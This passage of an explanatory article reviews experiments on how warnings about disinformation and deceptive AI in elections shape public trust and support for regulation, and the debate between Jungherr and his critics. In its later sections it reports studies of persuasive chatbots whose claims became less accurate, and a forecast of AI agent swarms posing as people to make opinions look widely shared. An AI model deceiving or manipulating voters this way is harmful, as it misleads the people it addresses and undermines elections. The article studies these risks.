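| Operations | 50–68% | 48–64% |

People objected most to deception, but they disliked nearly everything they were asked about. AI characters that openly present a campaign's positions to voters worried 68 percent of respondents, almost as many as deceptive robocalls did (69 percent).

In the second study, Jungherr and colleagues randomly assigned 1,985 people to read about one of the three kinds of use or to read nothing. Those who read about deception were more worried than the other groups and more likely to see a breach of norms. They also felt less in control of their lives. But they did not rate elections as significantly less fair or the parties as significantly less likable.

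The clearest result concerned regulation. Participants were asked about a proposal that powerful AI systems be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being" (preprint, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke 2025). In the control group, 29 percent supported this, as did 38 percent of those who had read about deception. Each group had just under 500 people, so by a rough calculation the true difference is between 3 and 15 percentage points. By a standard conversion, the effect is about 0.2 standard deviations, twice the effect of the alarmist article on support for restricting speech. People who read about deception also favored stricter oversight of AI in elections and wanted regulators to put safety before innovation.

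In the third study, Jungherr and colleagues tested whether voters would punish a party for deceiving them. They recruited 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents in separate samples, and told some about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about such uses by Republican candidates. Democrats and Republicans both recognized a breach of norms when their own side was responsible, but neither liked their party significantly less. Independents did not significantly lower their ratings of either party. Further tests, designed to show that an effect is negligible and not just undetected, ruled out any substantial change.

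Support for a ban on AI rose again, but the article reports a significant increase only among Democrats, which occurred whichever party was to blame. In the control group, 39 percent of Republicans already favored a ban, compared with 28 percent of Democrats.

Jungherr and colleagues conclude that parties have little electoral reason to avoid deceptive AI, while the harm falls on the technology as a whole. They fear that broad bans would hold back harmless uses without reducing the danger much. In the preprint, they warned of "overly restrictive" policies. In the published version, they are more cautious and point out that strong public concern about guns has often failed to produce legislation in the United States. But they still state that deceptive AI "erodes public trust", which is hard to reconcile with the finding that ratings of election fairness did not change.

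These studies are only indirect evidence on whether alarmist warnings about AI do harm. Participants read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters, so they may have been reacting to the deception rather than to an exaggerated account of its effects. Jungherr and colleagues call the preference for safety "rational considering perceived threats". To test the effect of alarmism, they would have needed to compare reactions to two articles about the same deceptive uses, one with evidence on how many voters such deception reaches or persuades and one without.

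They do offer one reason to think news coverage matters. In a content analysis of 3,333 news articles about AI in American elections, about 64 percent discussed deception and only about 9 percent discussed operations or outreach. If reading about deception once increases support for a ban, years of such coverage may already have done so. But as with the alarmist article, participants read no more than one short text, and the researchers did not test whether the effect lasted.

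### Which results recur

Warnings most consistently affect people's views of misinformation itself. Alarmist messages made people in the United States, Austria and the Czech Republic see it as a greater threat, and messages that played down the threat or put it in context usually had the opposite effect. Experiments have also repeatedly found that warnings reduce trust in information, although people shift some of the lost trust to other sources.

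The findings on satisfaction with democracy are much less consistent. Alarmist messages lowered satisfaction in both American experiments that compared them directly with a control group, but the European experiment found no effect. Reassuring messages lowered satisfaction in one of the American experiments and made no difference in the other. Support for restrictions rose in both projects that measured it, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch worked on both, and the restrictions concerned online speech in one and AI in the other.

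## AI in elections and the dispute over how loudly to warn

Since 2023 Jungherr has argued that alarm about generative AI in elections, like alarm about disinformation, goes beyond the evidence. He accepts that AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but doubts that it helps such content reach many more people or change their minds. Those who favor louder warnings reply that the small effects measured so far are a poor guide to what newer AI can do or how years of falsehoods affect a society.

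### Jungherr's statements on AI

In the slides for an April 2023 talk, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jungherr wrote that AI gives people more ways to spread false information deliberately and also produces plausible errors that nobody intended. But platforms such as Facebook and YouTube can use AI to find and block falsehoods. He expected people to depend more on institutions that check information, which would give news organizations a chance to compete on reliability.

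He went into more detail at the press briefing of June 4, 2024, where he described two risks that he took seriously, according to the transcript from Science Media Center Germany. One is that people without money or skill can now make striking images for their own political groups. An image can rouse members even if they don't believe the pictured event happened, because it shows the world as they already think it is. The other risk arises after an attack or an accident, when many people are searching for news and little reliable information exists. The American researcher danah boyd has called such gaps "data voids", and someone could use AI to fill one quickly with material that search engines treat as relevant.

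Jungherr doubted that many people would look for this material or believe it, and he thought established journalism could put it in context. He said generative AI would become an ordinary tool of communication and was no "game changer". His doubts concern reach and persuasion, so they don't rule out the first risk, because an image can matter by stirring up people who already agree with it.

At the same briefing he cited the 2022 experiment and gave an example of the coverage he objects to. Journalists had reported on 50,000 pro-Russian accounts that analysts had uncovered. They gave the number of accounts and posts, but as far as Jungherr knew, they had not tried to find out how many people saw the posts or whether the posts influenced the news. He said that the report on *Tagesschau*, Germany's best-known television news program, had incomparably greater reach and effect than the accounts.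 In his view, Russia and China pay for such campaigns because they count on their targets to publicize them.

The claim about reach is plausible because a national news program has an audience of millions, but the claim about effect is a guess. Jungherr offered no measurement of how the broadcast affected its viewers, even though he had just complained that nobody was measuring the effect of the accounts.

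Jungherr said that digital disinformation would not influence the European election. He was more concerned about Russia's ties to right-wing populist parties, and he thought that only a fraction of foreign influence was visible online.

He was more optimistic about AI at a second briefing on January 8, 2025, six weeks before Germany's federal election. (The transcript, Science Media Center's *Wirkung sozialer Medien im Wahlkampf* (2025) ["The Effect of Social Media in Election Campaigns"], is misdated 2024.) He did not expect a flood of fakes for the time being, and he urged campaigns to experiment with AI, for instance by offering material in more languages or letting voters question a chatbot about a party's program. He argued that earlier fears had proved exaggerated. His main example was Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that gave the impression it could use Facebook data to tailor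 advertising to each voter's personality.

Later that month, Jungherr (2025), in *Wahlkampf digital* ("Digital Campaigning"), wrote that campaigns had already used AI for forgeries, but that the forgeries' power to mislead appeared limited and "should not be overestimated". He was more worried about other consequences. Cheap automated content could put further financial pressure on journalism and leave people who can't or won't pay for news with worse information. The companies that build AI models could gain political influence while outside researchers and regulators lose the ability to judge how the models work. He also warned that democracy will suffer if only its opponents learn to use digital tools well, a risk he blamed on the inertia of established parties.

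Jungherr's overview article *Political Disinformation* emphasizes regulation. He distinguishes harms to individuals, to groups and to public debate, and warns that measures against disinformation can suppress dissent and weaken a society's ability to process information. He still studies what could go wrong with AI, and his profile at the Bavarian research institute bidt, *Prof. Dr. Andreas Jungherr*, lists a project on how far language models align with Russian propaganda.

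### Applying the experiment to AI

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay make the most direct use of the 2022 experiment in the debate about AI. In *Generative AI and elections*, a Reuters Institute summary of their work, they write that people have overestimated generative AI's influence on election outcomes. In the underlying 2025 paper, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they cite Jungherr and Rauchfleisch for the claim that portraying AI as an outsized threat to elections may itself reduce public trust and confidence in democratic institutions. They also fear that strict rules would discourage legitimate political speech, and point out that governments have explored AI propaganda themselves.

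The experiment gives this claim only indirect support. It took place more than six months before the release of ChatGPT, and neither its hypotheses nor its questions mentioned AI. It also measured satisfaction with democracy rather than trust in institutions. Applying the result to AI means assuming that readers react to warnings about a new technology as they did to warnings about made-up news. The reaction to warnings about AI could well be stronger, because by 2022 Americans had already heard about made-up news for years and had less to learn from one more article.

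The closest evidence on whether the findings about disinformation warnings extend to AI is mixed. When Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) had Americans read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns, support for a ban on AI rose, but ratings of election fairness did not change significantly. The case for extending the findings to AI is therefore stronger for demands for regulation than for trust.

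The Future of Free Speech, which campaigns for free expression, has used the argument against alarm in lobbying on the European Union's plan to protect democracy from foreign interference. Its *EU Democracy Shield Response* (2025) cites Jungherr and Schroeder's article among more than a dozen studies as evidence that people often overstate the prevalence and impact of disinformation. It adds that concern about misinformation seems to be highest in liberal democracies and unrelated to how much of it circulates there. Most of the studies it lists appeared before generative AI was in wide use, so they are weak grounds for a policy on AI.

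### The case for a louder warning

In 2024, a year of many national elections, prominent institutions treated AI as a serious new danger. The Munich Security Conference, which brings together politicians and security officials, said policymakers were "rightly alarmed" by AI's potential to strengthen disinformation campaigns. It also noted that people use AI fakes to harass women and members of vulnerable groups and drive them out of politics. Studies that measure only whether fakes change votes would miss that harm.

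Philipp Müller, a communication researcher at the University of Mannheim, responded to Jungherr at both briefings. In 2024, he agreed that the available evidence suggests disinformation has limited reach, according to the transcript from Science Media Center Germany. In the German studies that he knew of, fewer than 10 percent of participants visited a disinformation website even once in about 30 days. But these studies record website visits. Only the platforms have data on how much disinformation people see while scrolling through their feeds, and they don't share it.

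Müller's main objection was that the effects of disinformation accumulate. He described a constant background noise of disinformation that, over nearly a decade, had shifted the limits of what people could say in public and sown doubt about democracy. He guessed that without it the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, would poll a few percentage points lower, though he said nobody could seriously put a number on this. To test his guess, researchers would have to rerun the past ten years without digital disinformation.

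Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also assume that small effects add up when they treat the small effect of one alarmist article as important. If repetition can turn the small effects of warnings into a real harm, it can do the same for disinformation, and no experiment has measured either process over years. Jungherr could answer that most people see far more warnings than disinformation, and the American studies of reach support him. That answer works for the average citizen but less well for the minority who see false stories every day. Jungherr himself made an exception for cumulative effects in January 2025, when he described the influence of media as small.

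At the 2025 briefing, however, Müller said that dramatic coverage of social media might harm democracy more than the discussions on social media do, according to the Science Media Center transcript. He also considered lies by politicians a much bigger problem than hidden operators, bots or AI systems that feed invented news into social networks.

A similar disagreement appeared in the journal *Nature* in June 2024. *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, a review by Budak and colleagues, found that few people see much false information. In the same issue, Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) argued in *Misinformation Poses a Bigger Threat to Democracy Than You Might Think* that efforts to combat misinformation are warranted and urgent. They answered the worry about who decides what is true by pointing to facts established beyond reasonable doubt, such as the absence of widespread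 fraud in the 2020 American presidential election.

The two articles conflict less than their titles suggest. Budak and colleagues wrote mainly about what people encounter online, while the claim of a stolen election got much of its influence from Donald Trump and the news coverage he received. Someone can believe both that few people see false stories from obscure websites and that falsehoods endanger democracy. The question for warnings about AI is then whether AI mainly helps obscure sources or also helps politicians who already have an audience.

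AI may also persuade people in ways that earlier research did not cover. Müller reported in 2024 that deepfake videos in the first experiments were not much more persuasive than written disinformation with the same content. Newer experiments have examined conversations, in which an AI system can respond to each objection. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training and instructing the models to persuade made a bigger difference than tailoring arguments to the individual. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Roughly 40 percent of the effect remained after a month, which counts against Jungherr's view that persuasion usually fades quickly.

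Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, tested this on real elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a conversation with a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale, more than researchers usually find for video advertisements. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

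These effects are much larger than those of a single false story. But researchers recruited the participants to hold the conversations, whereas a campaign would first have to get undecided or hostile voters to talk to its chatbot. So the experiments weaken Jungherr's argument about persuasion more than his argument about reach. They also tested persuasion in general, much of it through accurate arguments. Jungherr has encouraged parties to offer voters chatbots.

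ntv's *KI überzeugt bei Debatten mehr als echte Politiker* (2026) ("AI More Convincing Than Real Politicians in Debates") reports on a study in which language models' imitations of politicians' statements sounded more convincing than the originals. The researchers warned that people could easily use such imitations to manipulate political debates.

Large numbers of AI agents posing as people might also overcome the problem of reach. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe groups of agents that keep stable identities, remember earlier exchanges and adjust their messages to the replies they get. Such agents could join many online communities and make an opinion look widely shared. Users would see the message in conversations with apparent neighbors or fellow enthusiasts rather than on a suspect website, so studies that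 count visits to known sources of false news would not detect this exposure.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that no clear evidence yet shows fully autonomous use of such agents at scale, so their article is a forecast. Part of that forecast rests on the fact that disinformation is already easier to produce. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) gives the example of foreign intelligence officials who were once limited by the languages their staff spoke and can now produce targeted disinformation in a native tongue. The same essay notes that AI also helps a challenger who can't afford professional campaign materials, which is close to Jungherr's hope for the technology.

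### What elections have shown

The 2024 elections mostly supported Jungherr's view. Shortly before the June briefing, OpenAI had reported on five influence operations that used its models and described their reach as tiny. Müller noted that the company had an interest in how people saw its products, but he thought it usually exaggerated the power of AI, which made this finding more believable. Jungherr also cites *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, in which Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found no deceptive intent in half of the cases. They judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

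Romania was the hardest case for anyone inclined to play down digital influence. A little-known candidate won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024 after a strong campaign on TikTok, and the constitutional court annulled the vote. Jungherr said at the January 2025 briefing that he would first look at who had organized voters in the countryside and who had paid for conventional advertising. He also wondered how well the mobile network covered rural Romania, but admitted he didn't know. He was right that a surprising result does not prove that TikTok caused it, but his alternative explanation was just as untested. The case was also mainly about coordinated promotion on a platform, and no role for AI was clearly established.

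By 2026, AI-generated material had become a regular feature of German campaigns. Before the September election in the state of Saxony-Anhalt, a deepfake newsreader on YouTube presented an invented story that the established parties could manipulate postal votes to cheat the AfD of victory. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Propaganda vor den Landtagswahlen* (2026) ("AI Propaganda before the State Elections") describes the video as one of many like it. Later that month, Euronews' *Netzwerk auf Youtube* (2026) ("Network on YouTube") reported on a large network of videos in which AI-generated experts analyzed German politics. Its *Wahlen in Deutschland* (2026) ("Elections in Germany") reported that fake videos were fueling accusations of election fraud.

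These videos attack people's willingness to accept election results, which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch feared warnings would also damage. The existence of the videos does not show how many viewers believed them, and coverage that describes only their number and technique would repeat the fault Jungherr found in reports on the 50,000 accounts. But the claim that a party is about to lose through fraud can do harm among its own supporters, even if nobody else takes it seriously.

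The German campaigns also suggest a problem with Jungherr's advice to experiment. Stephanie Geise, a communication researcher at the University of Bremen, said that far-right parties have fewer scruples about using every available means, including ethically questionable ones. ZeMKI, the university's media research center, quotes her in *Rechte KI-generierte Inhalte in Politik und Wahlkampf* (2026) ("Right-Wing AI-Generated Content in Politics and Campaigns"), which points to a newspaper article on how the AfD benefits from other parties' fairness. Jungherr had attributed the AfD's online success to its early and constant experimentation. If Geise is right, other parties could learn to use the same tools and still be at a disadvantage unless they also gave up their scruples.

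The British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster argued in an October 2026 report that the harm done by false information depends on its content and circumstances. This view fits the evidence better than a single verdict on AI. A fake image that entertains people who already dislike a politician is less dangerous than a false report about polling places on the morning of a vote, even if the same number of people see both.

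Jungherr wants journalists who report on a disinformation campaign to say whom it reached and how little is known about its effects. Müller accepts this, but thinks they should also correct individual false stories that are attracting a lot of attention. He said in 2024 that such corrections rarely win over committed believers, but do little damage and reassure the majority who already reject the story. The 2022 experiment tested an alarmist article about a general danger rather than a correction of a particular false story, so its results are no reason for journalists to leave a widely seen fake uncorrected.
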